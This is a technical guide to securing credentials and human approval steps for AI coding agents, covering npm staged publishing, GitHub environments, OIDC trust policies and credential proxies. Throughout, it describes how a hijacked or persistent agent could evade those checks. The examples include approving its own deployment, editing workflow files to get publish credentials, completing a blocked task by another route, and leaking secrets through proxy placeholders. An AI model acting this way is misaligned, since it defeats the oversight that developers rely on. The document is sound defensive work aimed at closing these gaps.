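The `Notification` hook doesn't run for every wait. If the organisation's policy requires a check by the Claude app on her device, that check comes before the permission prompt and doesn't trigger the hook. If the app is disconnected, Claude receives a failure after the ten-minute limit and may try again, so six attempts could take an hour without an alert.

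When a `tsh` command is waiting for approval, Claude Code has no permission prompt to report, because it has already allowed the command and is waiting for it to finish. The developer can run `tsh` through a small script that sends her the address it prints, or keep the desktop app Teleport Connect open on her laptop. The app detects the request and lets her approve or cancel it, so she doesn't have to trust a link in a message.

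The chat message should only tell the user that a request is waiting. If a reply such as "yes" counts as approval, anyone who can post in that chat can approve, possibly including the coding agent, whose script has a token for the chat.

### Why a request should expire

An ordinary Claude Code permission prompt waits indefinitely, which is reasonable for a file edit. A request for production access should have a time limit and fail closed, meaning that the action doesn't happen if nobody answers or the server is unreachable.

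If the action instead goes ahead after ten minutes without an objection, a user who is asleep or on a plane is unprotected. An attacker could exploit this by sending the request at night.

Expiry also protects a developer from approving a request that is out of date. A script written at 11:00 may be harmful at 14:00 if a colleague has since changed the table it uses. Without expiry, old requests pile up, especially if the coding agent retries, and a developer who returns to five similar requests may approve the same change twice. A short time limit also gives an attacker less time to persuade her to approve a request he started.

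The server needs separate limits for how long a request can wait for approval and how long the resulting credential lasts. Ten minutes gives the approver time to find her security key, while the credential can be as short as Teleport's one minute because the program is already waiting to use it. A longer wait is reasonable for Descope's overnight approval, since the airline is holding the same fare until morning.

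When an approval request expires, the error must not prompt the coding agent to finish the job another way. The agent may still try, and a database password in a configuration file would let it do so without approval. That password has to be removed for the approval step to be effective.

### The 11:00 database change

In the example working day, the coding agent needs to change the production database at 11:00, while the developer is at a café. With an approval server, she only needs a phone or laptop with internet access to approve the change, whereas forwarding would require her to be connected to the office machine at that moment.

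The quickest way to approve a remote action uses Teleport. The coding agent runs `tsh ssh --headless` to log in as `deploy`, and the developer gets an alert and touches her security key to approve. She approves the login rather than a specific script, so the `deploy` account should be able to run only the program that applies changes a colleague has already reviewed.

A team willing to build more can let the server make the change. The database password then stays on that server, and the coding agent never has it:

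| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | The coding agent submits its script. The server stores it, hashes it, notes the current version of the database's structure and sends a request that expires at 11:10 |
| 11:03 | The developer reads the script on her laptop, enters her PIN and touches her key |
| 11:03 | The server checks the signature and the flags, confirms that the structure hasn't changed and runs the stored script once |
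| 11:04 | The coding agent receives the result |
| 11:10, if she hasn't answered | The server deletes the request, and the coding agent gets an error and moves on to other work |

If the change is meant to fix an outage, the approval request should also go to an on-call colleague, so that a dead phone battery doesn't prolong the outage.

She can test either version on a practice database, with the coding agent making the requests:

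1. Reject a request. The command should fail and the database should stay as it was.
2. Ignore a request until it expires, then open the old link and try to approve it. The server should refuse.
3. Approve a request, and run the same command again. It should need a new approval.
4. Disconnect the approval server and repeat the command. Nothing should change.
5. With the second version, have someone alter one character of the stored script between the approval and the run. The server should reject the signature.
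6. Ask the coding agent to make the change without using the approval server. If it succeeds, it has found a credential that the inventory missed.

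## Holding finished work until a person approves it

A request that expires after ten minutes is useful only if somebody can answer it in that time. When the work can wait longer, an unattended job can finish everything except the last step, store the result and stop. The developer approves the result on a device she trusts when she gets back. An operation that a job prepares this way, and that takes effect only after a person approves it, is called a held action.

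No program is waiting for the approver's answer, so the coding agent can start its next task. The design works only if the job can't alter the result after storing it and can't perform the last step with its own credential. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, made a service of this kind, called staged publishing, generally available on 22 May 2026.

### From the CI job to the published package

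An ordinary `npm publish` releases a new version with no further step. With staged publishing, as npm describes it, a release goes like this:

1. The CI job builds and tests the package, then runs `npm stage publish`. The command packs the project into a tarball, a single archive file, and uploads it to a queue. It never asks for a second factor, so the job can end.
2. npm scans the tarball for malware. The scan typically takes about five minutes and can take 15 or more at busy times, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). GitHub owns npm.
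3. A maintainer, meaning someone with the right to publish the package, finds it in the Staged Packages tab on npmjs.com or with `npm stage list`. She can fetch the tarball with `npm stage download` and the entry's identifier.
4. She clicks "Approve" or runs `npm stage approve`. Either way, npm asks for two-factor authentication (2FA), a proof of identity on top of her login, such as a touch on a security key.
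5. npm publishes the stored tarball. If she rejects it instead, which also takes 2FA, npm removes it from the queue.

Since 3 September 2026, maintainers have had to wait for the scan to finish before they can approve. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* explains that the approval button stays inactive until then and that the page updates the status every minute. A finished scan doesn't mean the package is safe. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* reports that the security firm Aikido found four newly published packages carrying a known worm, in a file identical to one whose hash had been public since May.

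The job needs npm's command-line tool, version 11.15.0 or later. If the package is new, npm publishes an empty placeholder, version `0.0.0-stage`, so the package's name becomes public before anyone has approved anything.

### Closing the ways around the queue

npm warns that staged publishing doesn't by itself make an account more secure. Direct publishing keeps working while other versions wait in the queue, so a hijacked coding agent that can run `npm publish` has no reason to use the queue. The team has to take that ability away from its automation.

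For CI, the main tool is trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a short-lived token from a named workflow instead of a stored secret. Each trusted publishing configuration has a separate permission for direct publishing. If the team leaves it off, the configuration is stage-only, and npm rejects `npm publish` from that workflow. The workflow's token can't approve a staged package either.

According to npm, configurations created before 20 May 2026 allow direct publishing, while those created after 3 September only allow staging unless someone changes the setting. A package can have up to ten configurations, and npm accepts a request that matches any one of them. One forgotten old configuration can therefore still allow direct publishing, even if all the others only allow staging.

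Trusted publishing doesn't support self-hosted runners, so a team that builds on its own machines still needs a token. For these teams, GitHub introduced tokens that can stage a new version but not publish it (*Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation*, 2026).

Stage-only access still allows some changes that take effect at once. People who install a package without naming a version get whichever version the `latest` label, or dist-tag, points to, and a stage-only token can move dist-tags. Since 30 September, a stage-only trusted publishing configuration can also be allowed to move them, though this is off by default (GitHub, *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing*, 2026). A hijacked coding agent with this permission couldn't release new code, but it could point `latest` back to an old version with a known security hole, and no maintainer would get an approval request.

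The team can test the set-up with a scratch package, since a failed test may release something:

1. Run `npm publish` from the workflow. npm should reject it.
2. Run `npm stage publish` from the workflow, then try to install that version. The installation should fail.
3. Run `npm stage approve` in the coding agent's own session. It should stop at the 2FA prompt.
4. Run `npm dist-tag add` from the workflow. npm should refuse unless the team has granted that permission.
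5. Run `npm token list` and delete any token that bypasses 2FA.

### Tokens that skip the second factor

Step 5 concerns bypass tokens, which npm is gradually restricting. These tokens let a program publish without 2FA, so a coding agent that finds one in a configuration file can release a package while the developer is asleep.

npm created the option while it was tightening its other rules. GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) made 2FA the default for new tokens that can write to packages, and added a "Bypass 2FA" setting for automation. A month later, GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) announced the end of npm's older tokens and suggested the bypass setting for CI jobs. In July 2026, GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* set out two limits on the new tokens. The announcement of 31 July, GitHub's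 *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), put the first into effect.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | New write tokens require 2FA by default, and the bypass option appears |
| 9 December 2025 | npm revokes the older "classic" tokens, 20 days after the date it first gave |
| 8 July 2026 | GitHub announces limits on bypass tokens for early August 2026 and about January 2027 |
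| 31 July 2026 | The August limit starts slightly early. Bypass tokens can no longer create tokens, change maintainers or package access, or edit trusted publishing settings |
| 18 September 2026 | GitHub introduces stage-only tokens and repeats the January target |
| January 2027 (target) | Bypass tokens lose direct publishing. They can still read private packages and stage new versions |

The July change protects the queue by preventing a hijacked coding agent with a bypass token from switching a stage-only configuration back to direct publishing or adding a maintainer of its choosing.

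A team can block bypass tokens from publishing now, without waiting for January. Each package has a "Require two-factor authentication and disallow tokens" setting, which does this and still allows trusted publishing.

### Holding any job with a GitHub environment

GitHub's CI service, GitHub Actions, has a more general hold that also works for websites, servers and databases. An environment is a named target, such as `production`, to which a repository can attach secrets and rules. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes the rule that matters here, called required reviewers:

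1. The team creates the environment, stores the production password in it and names up to six people or teams as reviewers.
2. The build and test jobs run as usual. The job that refers to the environment doesn't start.
3. GitHub notifies the reviewers. One of them opens the run and clicks "Approve and deploy" or "Reject". A single approval is enough, and a rejection makes the workflow fail.
4. After the approval, the job starts and can read the password for the first time.

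Withholding the password until step 4 is the strongest part of the design, because a hijacked job has nothing to steal while it waits.

By default, GitHub's approval rule lets reviewers approve runs they started themselves and lets administrators skip approval. A team can change both settings. The rule isn't available for private repositories on GitHub's Free, Pro or Team plans.

An environment also holds a job that hasn't run yet, whereas npm's queue holds a finished file. If the job downloads the latest version of a library after approval, the reviewer has approved a build that didn't exist yet. An earlier job can avoid this by building the file and recording its hash, so that the protected job only checks the hash and deploys the file.

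### A click, a code or a touch

A reviewer who is already signed in to GitHub can probably approve a deployment just by clicking a button in her browser, since GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* lists no other step. GitHub asks people to authenticate again before some sensitive actions, such as adding an SSH key, but the incomplete list of examples in its *Sudo mode* doesn't include approving a deployment. After one such check, GitHub doesn't ask again until two hours pass without a sensitive action.

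GitHub also lets programs approve deployments, so the developer may not need to click anything. The API description reproduced in AprovanLabs' *Review pending deployments for a workflow run* allows a required reviewer to approve with a token that has the broad `repo` permission. If the developer is a reviewer and her coding agent has such a token of hers, the agent can approve its own deployment. Preventing self-review stops this only for runs that GitHub records under her name. It is safer to give the agent a narrower token and test whether it can make the approval call.

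| How she approves | What it shows | Who or what could imitate her |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks "Approve and deploy" on GitHub | Somebody or something used her account | A program with her browser session or a suitable token |
| Types a one-time code for npm | Somebody or something had the secret that generates the codes | A program that can read that secret |
| Touches a security key for npm | A person was at the device | Anyone who has the key, and its PIN if it needs one |

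The one-time code is a six-digit number that an authenticator app computes from a stored secret and the time, so any program that obtains the secret can compute it too. This is a risk if the secret is in a password manager that the coding agent can open. GitHub announced in *Strengthening npm security* (2025) that npm would stop accepting new set-ups that use these codes and phase out existing ones in favour of passkeys and security keys. A developer who still approves with codes should switch before relying on staged publishing.

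Even the maintainer's touch is weaker evidence that she approved a particular package than the signed approvals in the previous section. npm's challenge appears to be an ordinary sign-in, so linking her touch to the tarball depends on npm's records. Maintainers can see those records in the package's version history, which shows whether each version was staged, approved or rejected.

A late approval shows, for example, that somebody with the approver's key accepted a finished release at 14:00. It doesn't show whether anyone was watching the coding agent at 13:00. In one respect it is more valuable than a live approval, because the approver has the test results and the finished file in front of her and isn't answering a prompt every 12 minutes.

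### What the approver can't see

The package tarball contains whatever the build produced, often thousands of lines compressed into one. A compromised build tool can add code that appears in no commit, so a reviewer who looked only at the changes on GitHub would approve the package without seeing that code.

npm can attach provenance, a signed record of the repository, commit and workflow that produced a package. It is useful for spotting a package that someone built elsewhere, but it doesn't vouch for the code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* describes a malicious release from September 2026 with valid provenance. The attacker could push to the project's main branch, and the project's own workflow did the publishing. A stage-only configuration would have stopped that workflow from releasing the package by itself. The approver would still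 have had to notice the malicious code, a single line in a 99 KB file.

The most practical check is to compare the staged package with the version that people are already using:

1. Download the staged tarball with `npm stage download`, and the current release with `npm pack` followed by the package's name and version.
2. Unpack them into two folders and run `diff -r` on the folders. Don't install or run the new package.
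3. Read `package.json` first, for new dependencies and install scripts. Then look for new files, and for changed files that don't match any change in the source.
4. If the build gives identical output every time, rebuild the package from the reviewed commit on another machine and compare the hashes. This catches tampering that a person would miss.

She should do this on a computer that the coding agent can't control, because a hijacked agent could change what `diff` shows her. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* likewise recommends staging from CI and approving from a trusted device.

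Many approvers will skip reviewing the work. A single 2FA challenge on npmjs.com can now cover up to 100 packages, though npm is still rolling this out. pnpm, an alternative package manager, also approves several versions with one code. Projects that release dozens of packages together need this, since otherwise a maintainer would have to repeat the challenge for each one. But one challenge for 100 packages is weak evidence that anyone looked at each of them.

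Opinions on the feature differ for this reason. InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available, Adding a Human Approval Step* quotes a security researcher who wants every npm publisher to turn it on at once, and a Reddit commenter who says it slows the spread of attacks. Both seem right, because a worm that steals CI credentials can't publish itself from one package to the next on its own if each release needs a person's touch, even if the person gives it carelessly.

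### Signing the commits afterwards

Commits can wait for a person in much the same way. When Haacked, the developer who signs from a coffee shop, has no live SSH connection, he commits unsigned and later signs the whole batch with this command:

```
git rebase --exec "git commit --amend --no-edit -S" <starting point>
```

Git remakes and signs every commit after the starting point, so he gets one fingerprint prompt after another.

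In the invented working day, the coding agent makes 20 commits while the developer is away. When she returns at 14:00, she should pause the agent, because the command rewrites the branch it is working on. She should start from the last commit she signed, at 09:54. If she starts from the main branch, as Haacked's shortcut does by default, she also signs her five morning commits again and gets 25 prompts instead of 20.

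Signing a commit changes its identifier, and each commit's identifier depends on the one before it, so all 20 get new ones. By 14:00 the coding agent has already pushed 19 of the originals, so she has to overwrite the branch on GitHub with `git push --force-with-lease`, and the tests will probably run again. This is a small nuisance on a branch that nobody else uses, but on a shared branch it can disrupt colleagues' work, and it is better to leave the old commits there unsigned.

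A signature made this way proves that somebody with access to her key signed the commit. It doesn't prove that she wrote the change, read it or was there when the coding agent made it. If she signs twenty commits by fingerprint in a minute or two, she almost certainly hasn't read them. This can be worse than no signature, because GitHub will show "Verified" beside work that nobody has checked, and a colleague may be less careful as a result.

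Batch signing can also make an intruder's commit look like hers. If a hostile program added a 21st commit to the branch at noon, the command would sign it along with the others. Before signing, she should list the commits with `git log`, check that the number and the authors are what she expects, and read the combined changes.

If she reads the combined changes anyway, she can squash the 20 commits into one and sign that, so she gets one prompt for the changes she read. Teams that want a detailed history can instead let the coding agent sign its commits with its own key, as in the earlier set-up for restricted keys, and have her sign only the merge. The agent's signatures then identify its commits, and hers records her approval of the merge.

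### The 13:00 release

With a stage-only workflow, the 13:00 release in the invented day no longer hangs at a browser sign-in:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 13:00 | The CI job stages version 2.4.0 and ends. The coding agent starts its next task |
| About 13:05 | The malware scan finishes, and npm allows approval |
| 14:00 | The developer returns, downloads the package and compares it with version 2.3.0 |
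| 14:10 | She approves it and touches her key, and npm publishes it |

The release waits an hour, plus the ten minutes she spends checking it. For a routine release, this delay does almost no harm. She could instead approve it at 13:05 from the café with a passkey on her phone, but she would have no good way to inspect the package.

Nobody can install a staged version until a person approves it, so the wait also delays any task that depends on that version, such as updating another project to 2.4.0. The agent may treat the failed installation as a bug and try to work around it, so its instructions should explain that staged packages aren't available yet.

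The coding agent may also need to correct a release before anyone approves it. If it finds a mistake at 13:30, it can't stage 2.4.0 again until a maintainer rejects the first attempt, because the queue has reserved that number. It will probably stage 2.4.1 instead, so the developer comes back to two versions. She should approve 2.4.1 and reject 2.4.0. Each version carries the label it received at staging, normally `latest`, so if she approves both and approves 2.4.0 last, new users might get the version with the mistake.

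An hour's wait is too long if the release fixes a security hole that attackers are already using. Any maintainer with publishing rights can approve a staged package, so a colleague can do it. The team should arrange this in advance, because losing a security key can cause a much longer delay. GitHub says npm makes high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone signs in with a recovery code. GitHub extended this hold to all accounts in September. A sole maintainer who loses her key on Monday morning probably can't approve anything until Thursday.

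## Issuing a short-lived credential for each task

A package release can wait an hour for a person to approve it, but a coding agent that pushes code six times a day can't sensibly wait each time. Each push still needs a credential. Many teams store a token where the agent can read it, but anyone who copies that token can use it until somebody revokes it. It is safer to issue a credential when a task needs one, limit it to that task, and let it expire soon afterwards. This requires no action from the developer, so it works the same whether she is at her desk or asleep.

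CI jobs can get a short-lived credential through workload identity, in which the platform signs a statement identifying the running job. A coding agent in a sandbox more often uses a credential proxy, a service outside the sandbox that adds the real credential to permitted requests.

### How a job proves which job it is

GitHub Actions makes these statements with OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for signed statements about identity that also lies behind many "sign in with" buttons on websites. Suppose the production database change in the invented working day runs as a GitHub Actions job, and the database is in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. Following GitHub's description, the exchange works like this:

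1. An administrator creates a role in AWS, which is a set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily. She attaches a trust policy, the rule for which jobs may use the role.
2. The job starts and requests a statement from GitHub's token service. It can do this only if the workflow grants it the `id-token: write` permission.
3. GitHub fills in a list of facts about the job, called claims, and signs them.
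4. The job sends the signed statement to AWS.
5. AWS checks the signature and the expiry time, then compares the claims with the trust policy.
6. If they match, AWS returns temporary access keys for the role.

The repository's settings contain no AWS key for an attacker to find. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* lists about 30 claims, and these matter most for the database job:

| Claim | Value in this example | What it identifies |
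|---|---|---|
| `iss` | GitHub's token service | Who signed the statement |
| `aud` | `sts.amazonaws.com` | The service that should accept it |
| `sub` | `repo:acme/shop:environment:production` | The repository and the GitHub environment |
| `ref` | `refs/heads/main` | The branch that triggered the run |
| `workflow_ref` | `acme/shop/.github/workflows/migrate.yml@refs/heads/main` | The workflow file and its branch |
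| `actor` | `alice` | The account that started the run |
| `exp` | A date and time | When the statement stops being valid |

None of these claims describes what the job is about to do to the database. The `actor` claim can also be misleading, because if the coding agent pushes with the developer's own token, GitHub records her account as having started the run even if she is away from her computer.

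If a malicious program sends a copy of the job's cloud credential elsewhere, that copy can keep working after the job ends. AWS isn't notified when the job ends, so the copy works until the keys expire, by default an hour after AWS issued them. GitHub describes the credential as available only for the duration of the job, which is true of the job's own copy.

### A rule that lets in too much

The trust policy decides how much the exchange is worth. The table sets a rule that is too broad for a role that can change the production database beside a corrected one:

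| Claim | Too broad | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| `aud` | Must equal `sts.amazonaws.com` | Must equal `sts.amazonaws.com` |
| `sub` | Must match the pattern `repo:acme/*` | Must equal `repo:acme/shop:environment:production` |

In the policy file, `StringLike` tests a pattern and `StringEquals` tests for an exact value.

The asterisk in the broad rule matches every branch of every repository that belongs to `acme`. BoostSecurity's *Weak GitHub OIDC Claim Verification* explains that any member of the organisation who can write to even one repository can then create a workflow that takes on the role. A coding agent with push access to a forgotten test repository can do the same if it may change workflow files. Datadog warns that without a proper condition on `sub`, a workflow in anybody's repository can take on the role, because GitHub signs statements for all its customers.

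The corrected rule names one repository and one environment, with no wildcard, but it doesn't check the branch. When a job uses an environment, GitHub puts the environment's name into `sub` in place of the branch. A coding agent could therefore add `environment: production` to a job on its own working branch and get a matching statement. The environment's settings in GitHub have to prevent that, by allowing only the main branch to use it or by requiring a reviewer.

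Akaike reports that since January 2026 AWS has also been able to check claims specific to GitHub and a few other providers. A trust policy can therefore test the environment and the branch separately.

If an organisation gives up its GitHub name, a stranger can register it, create a repository with the same name as the old one and receive the same `sub`. To prevent this, repositories created after 15 July 2026 get a `sub` that includes permanent ID numbers, such as `repo:acme@123456/shop@456789:environment:production`. Older repositories keep the previous format unless their owner opts in to the new one, renames them or transfers them.

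Renaming a repository can therefore break an exact rule. AWS then refuses the job, which is safe but inconvenient. Loosening the pattern to `repo:acme*` would restore access, but it would also match an organisation called `acme-tools`, which anyone could register.

### Publishing to npm without a stored token

Trusted publishing uses the same kind of exchange, but a maintainer fills in a form instead of writing a policy. For GitHub Actions, npm's form requires the owner, the repository and the workflow's file name. It also has an optional field for an environment, but no field for a branch.

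A coding agent that may push to a working branch and change workflow files can edit `publish.yml` on that branch so that the job runs on every push. Because the file name still matches, npm issues the credential, and a push that normally needs nobody's approval publishes a release. The team can prevent this by naming an environment in npm's form and restricting that environment to the main branch in GitHub. Limiting the configuration to staging, as described in the previous section, also requires a person to approve the release before it goes public.

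npm's example workflow contains another weakness. A single job installs the dependencies, builds the package, runs the tests and publishes, all with the `id-token: write` permission. Every program in that job can request a statement, including an install script in a dependency that nobody on the team has heard of. Two jobs are safer:

```
jobs:
  build:
    permissions:
      contents: read
    # install, build, test, save the tarball
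  publish:
    needs: build
    environment: npm-release
    permissions:
      id-token: write
    # fetch the tarball, publish it with --ignore-scripts
```

A malicious dependency can still put code into the tarball, but it can't request a credential and publish something of its own.

Stored tokens can hide a faulty rule. npm doesn't check the rule when a maintainer saves it, and its command-line tool falls back to any stored token. If somebody mistypes the workflow's name, the release may still succeed with the old token, and the team will wrongly believe that it has stopped using tokens. The job should have no token that can publish when the team tests the new rule. The team also has to test soon, because a new rule expires unless a publish succeeds within two days.

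GitHub acknowledges that until September 2026 some maintainers kept a long-lived token for releases that npm's single permitted rule couldn't cover. That reason no longer applies. Other maintainers had to change their workflows. When npm revoked long-lived tokens in response to a worm called Shai-Hulud 2.0, the developer who writes philna.sh (2026) had to rework a workflow that published with one.

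### A proxy that holds the GitHub token

A cloud agent needs to push throughout a session, and a token inside its virtual machine would be readable by every command it runs. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how Claude Code on the web avoids this:

1. Git, running inside the sandbox, logs in to Anthropic's proxy with a credential made only for that purpose.
2. The proxy verifies the credential and inspects the request, for example to make sure that it pushes only to the configured branch.
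3. If the request passes, the proxy attaches the real GitHub token and sends it on to GitHub.

A malicious program that steals the credential in step 1 gets no GitHub token. At most it can do what the proxy permits.

The proxy also limits which repositories a session can use. Requests to GitHub's API can reach only the repositories attached to the session, so a setup script that downloads a release file from another repository gets a 403 error. Anthropic's promise that GitHub credentials never enter the virtual machine covers only the environments it hosts, so a company that runs cloud sessions on its own servers has to check where the token is.

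The branch check only stops the coding agent from pushing to the main branch. It doesn't assess the code, so a hijacked coding agent can still push a harmful commit to its own branch, and a reviewer or the tests have to catch it.

### Secrets in cloud environment variables

Anthropic advises against pasting keys for services other than GitHub into the environment variables of a cloud session, because its cloud environments have no dedicated store for secrets. Each session starts by copying the values into ordinary variables that any command can read. Anyone who uses the environment can read them too, and on a team plan an administrator can share one environment with every member.

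Several consequences are easy to miss:

- **Running sessions keep the old value.** Changing a leaked key in the settings affects only new sessions. The developer has to revoke the key at the service that issued it.
- **Short-lived tokens fit badly.** A session never re-reads the settings, so a one-hour token that she pastes in at 09:00 is useless by 10:00.
- **Setup scripts can leave copies.** Anthropic saves the file system after the setup script runs and reuses it for about seven days. If the script writes a key to a file, later sessions start with that file.
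- **The default network limits don't contain a secret.** The permitted domains include everything under `amazonaws.com`, where any AWS customer can store files, including an attacker. Anthropic also filters outgoing traffic, but a team shouldn't rely on that to recognise its keys.

Secrets can also be uploaded with the code. When a developer starts a cloud session from a repository that Anthropic can't clone from GitHub, Claude Code uploads her local copy, including uncommitted changes to files that Git tracks. On macOS and Linux, it leaves out uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest they hold credentials, such as `.env`, but on native Windows it uploads those changes too.

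### Docker's proxy on the developer's own machine

Docker Sandboxes puts the proxy on the developer's computer, outside the sandbox. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes the steps:

1. The developer runs `sbx secret set github` on the host, which normally saves the token in the operating system's keychain.
2. A program in the sandbox sends a request to `api.github.com`. Where the token would be, it has only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`.
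3. The proxy recognises the domain and looks up the matching credential.
4. It overwrites the login header with the real token and forwards the request.

Docker's proxy filters requests by domain, so it is weaker than Anthropic's, which also checks the branch. One of Docker's examples fetches the token with `gh auth token`, which returns the developer's personal login token. The coding agent can't copy that token, but it can do anything on GitHub that the token allows, including pushing to other repositories. A token limited to one repository would fix this.

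Fetching the credential can reintroduce a presence check. Instead of storing a token, the developer can store a reference to an entry in 1Password. Docker fetches the value when the proxy needs it and keeps it for 55 minutes by default. If 1Password asks for a fingerprint, one approval probably covers 55 minutes of requests, and the next lookup waits for approval on a screen that she may not be near. With `--refresh on-demand`, Docker fetches the value for every use, which gives her more control but also more prompts.

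Docker handles one unattended case well. A third-party add-on, which Docker calls a kit, may need the user's approval before it can use a credential. If nobody is there to approve it, as in a CI job, the sandbox starts without the credential. Kits in an older format get their credentials without approval.

The real secret can still get into the sandbox in some cases. A kit can set the `passthrough` option, which sends in the real login token. Docker's experimental "custom secrets" carry a subtler risk, because the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real secret anywhere in a request to a permitted host. A hijacked coding agent could post the placeholder in a comment and, if the service displays comments, read the real secret back.

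### A draft design for a credential broker

A team with many coding agents may want one service that decides who gets which credential. Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, proposes such a broker and compares ways for it to provide access:

| Method | What the coding agent holds | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The broker forwards each request with the real credential | No real credential | Extra delay, and everything stops if the broker fails |
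| The broker issues a short-lived token | A real token for seconds or minutes | The service has to support such tokens |
| The broker lends the real credential and revokes it afterwards | The long-lived secret itself | If revocation fails, the secret stays live |

Hartman recommends short-lived tokens and discourages lending. Anthropic's and Docker's proxies both use forwarding.

In his design, the coding agent sends a signed request that names the service, the action and the lifetime it wants. The component that decides whether to allow the request never has access to credentials, and a separate component that makes no decisions issues the token, so an attacker has to take over both to issue credentials at will. Low-risk requests pass automatically. For moderate-risk requests, a person gets a notification and has five minutes by default to answer, after which the broker refuses the request.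 The riskiest requests need a security key or passkey.

Hartman also considers a hijacked coding agent that writes a persuasive reason for its request. He rates the remaining risk as none, because the automatic decision ignores the reason. But his design also shows the reason to the person who approves moderate-risk requests, who can be persuaded by it. The broker should instead show that person a description it builds from the request itself.

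The proposal is at an early stage. Hartman submitted it to the IETF on 29 March 2026 as an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may file. It was version 00, no IETF group had adopted it, and it was due to expire on 30 September. A later draft by Sweeney, which expires in January 2027, has a similar aim and would tie each delegated token to particular operations.

### Six pushes, counted in minutes

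In the hypothetical day, the coding agent pushes six times, once every 80 minutes from 09:50. Instead of giving it a standing token, the team could register a GitHub App, which provides a program with its own identity and permissions. A small service outside the sandbox would keep the app's private key and request a new token, limited to one repository, just before each push.

The table counts the minutes in which a working token exists, first when each token expires after an hour and then when the service revokes each token ten minutes after issuing it.

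| | One eight-hour day | While the developer is away, 10:00 to 14:00 | A full week with five working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standing token | 480 | 240 | 10,080 |
| Six one-hour tokens | 330 | 180 | 1,800 |
| Six tokens, each revoked after ten minutes | 60 | 30 | 300 |

Hourly tokens reduce the time a credential is live during the working day by only 150 of 480 minutes, because once the pushes start, a token is live for 60 of every 80 minutes. The last token, issued at 16:30, stays live for half an hour after the working day ends, and only the weekly figure includes that half hour. Most of the reduction comes at night and at weekends, when the standing token still works but the short-lived ones have expired. During the day, revocation makes a bigger difference than hourly expiry, cutting the 480 minutes to 60.

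GitHub returns an `expires_at` time with each installation access token, and a program can revoke the token it holds by sending `DELETE /installation/token`. If the program crashes after the push but before revoking the token, the token stays live until it expires.

### Theft, misuse and two attacks from 2026

Those minutes measure how likely a thief is to find a working token if he copies the coding agent's files at a random moment. They are a poor measure of the risk from a malicious program that stays in the session, because it can wait for the 11:10 push, use the token within a second, and do the same at 12:30.

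A thief who steals a short-lived token can use it from another machine until it expires, and Hartman lists the theft of such tokens from memory as a serious threat. When GitHub introduced trusted publishing in July 2025, it claimed that its credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused", which is too strong if read literally. Hartman proposes binding each token to a private key that has to sign every request. This stops a thief who copies only the token, but a program inside the session can still use the key without copying it.

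Expiry also doesn't stop a job from misusing a credential it is entitled to. If hidden text in a web page hijacks the coding agent, the platform still grants the agent's next token request because it comes from the right repository and workflow. Nobody judges whether the push or release makes sense. A narrower credential, such as a role that can only apply reviewed database changes, limits the damage, but only a person or a separate check can refuse a harmful action that the credential permits.

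Two attacks from 2026 show the difference. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests to AI companies and holds the keys for all of them. In March, according to Hartman's second-hand account, attackers put credential-stealing code into LiteLLM packages on PyPI, Python's main package registry. The code collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, `.env` files and database passwords from machines that ran it. Hartman estimates that the attack affected about 500,000 corporate identities, but gives no source for the figure.

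Shorter credential lifetimes would have helped here. A one-hour cloud token will have expired if an attacker sorts through the stolen credentials the next day, while a database password works until somebody changes it. An SSH key held in a security key can't be copied. Human approval might have stopped the malicious release, but Hartman doesn't describe how the attackers published it.

The attack also shows a risk of credential proxies. They hold everyone's keys in one place, as LiteLLM did, so compromising a proxy exposes more than compromising one sandbox. A team should run its proxy on a separate machine and install as little else there as possible.

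In the GHAPPIER campaign, described in the previous section, the project's own workflow published the malicious package, so the attacker didn't need a stored token. A shorter credential lifetime would not have helped, because the credential went to the correct job, which used it immediately. Only a required approval would have held the release.

### Testing the limits

Most of these tests should end in a refusal:

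1. Run a job that requests the AWS role from a working branch, then from another repository in the organisation. AWS should refuse both.
2. Add the production environment to the job on the working branch and repeat. GitHub should refuse to start the job or hold it for a reviewer.
3. Remove every stored npm token that can publish from the workflow, then stage a test version. This one should succeed. `npm whoami` can't replace the test, because npm says it doesn't check trusted publishing permissions.
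4. In a cloud session, have the coding agent push to a second branch and download a release file from a repository that isn't attached. The proxy should block both.
5. Request a GitHub App token, revoke it and use it again at once, then a minute later. Hartman warns that services may remember an earlier decision for a while, so a revoked token can work a little longer than the log suggests.
6. Put a fake key with a recognisable value into a Docker sandbox's proxy, then search the sandbox's files and environment variables for it. If it turns up, so would the real one.

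## Running with no human check when a credential is used

A job that gets its credentials through workload identity or a credential proxy already uses them without a human check. A team can choose the same arrangement for other credentials, which is sensible for the 46 of 48 operations in the invented working day that don't need a person first. But until something goes wrong, a check that a team removed on purpose looks exactly like one that disappeared by accident.

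### How the check goes away

| What removes the check | On purpose | By accident |
|---|---|---|
| A key that needs no touch | An administrator permits one such key to run one program on one server | The security key kept failing over SSH, so the developer loaded an ordinary key file |
| A stored token | An administrator gives the coding agent a token for one repository | A token from an old project is still in a file that the coding agent can read |
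| Approval prompts turned off | The developer turns them off inside a sandbox that can't reach production | She clicks "don't ask again" to finish a task, and the rule stays |
| A machine identity, meaning an account that belongs to the coding agent and not to a person | Somebody chooses the account's permissions | The organisation shares a new secret with every repository, and the coding agent's access grows |

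Approval prompts cover commands, not credentials, but when a credential is unprotected, the prompt may be the only time a person sees the command that uses it.

Many developers have removed more checks than they probably meant to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`. Someone who adds that rule to run her tests also lets a Python script read a token and send it away.

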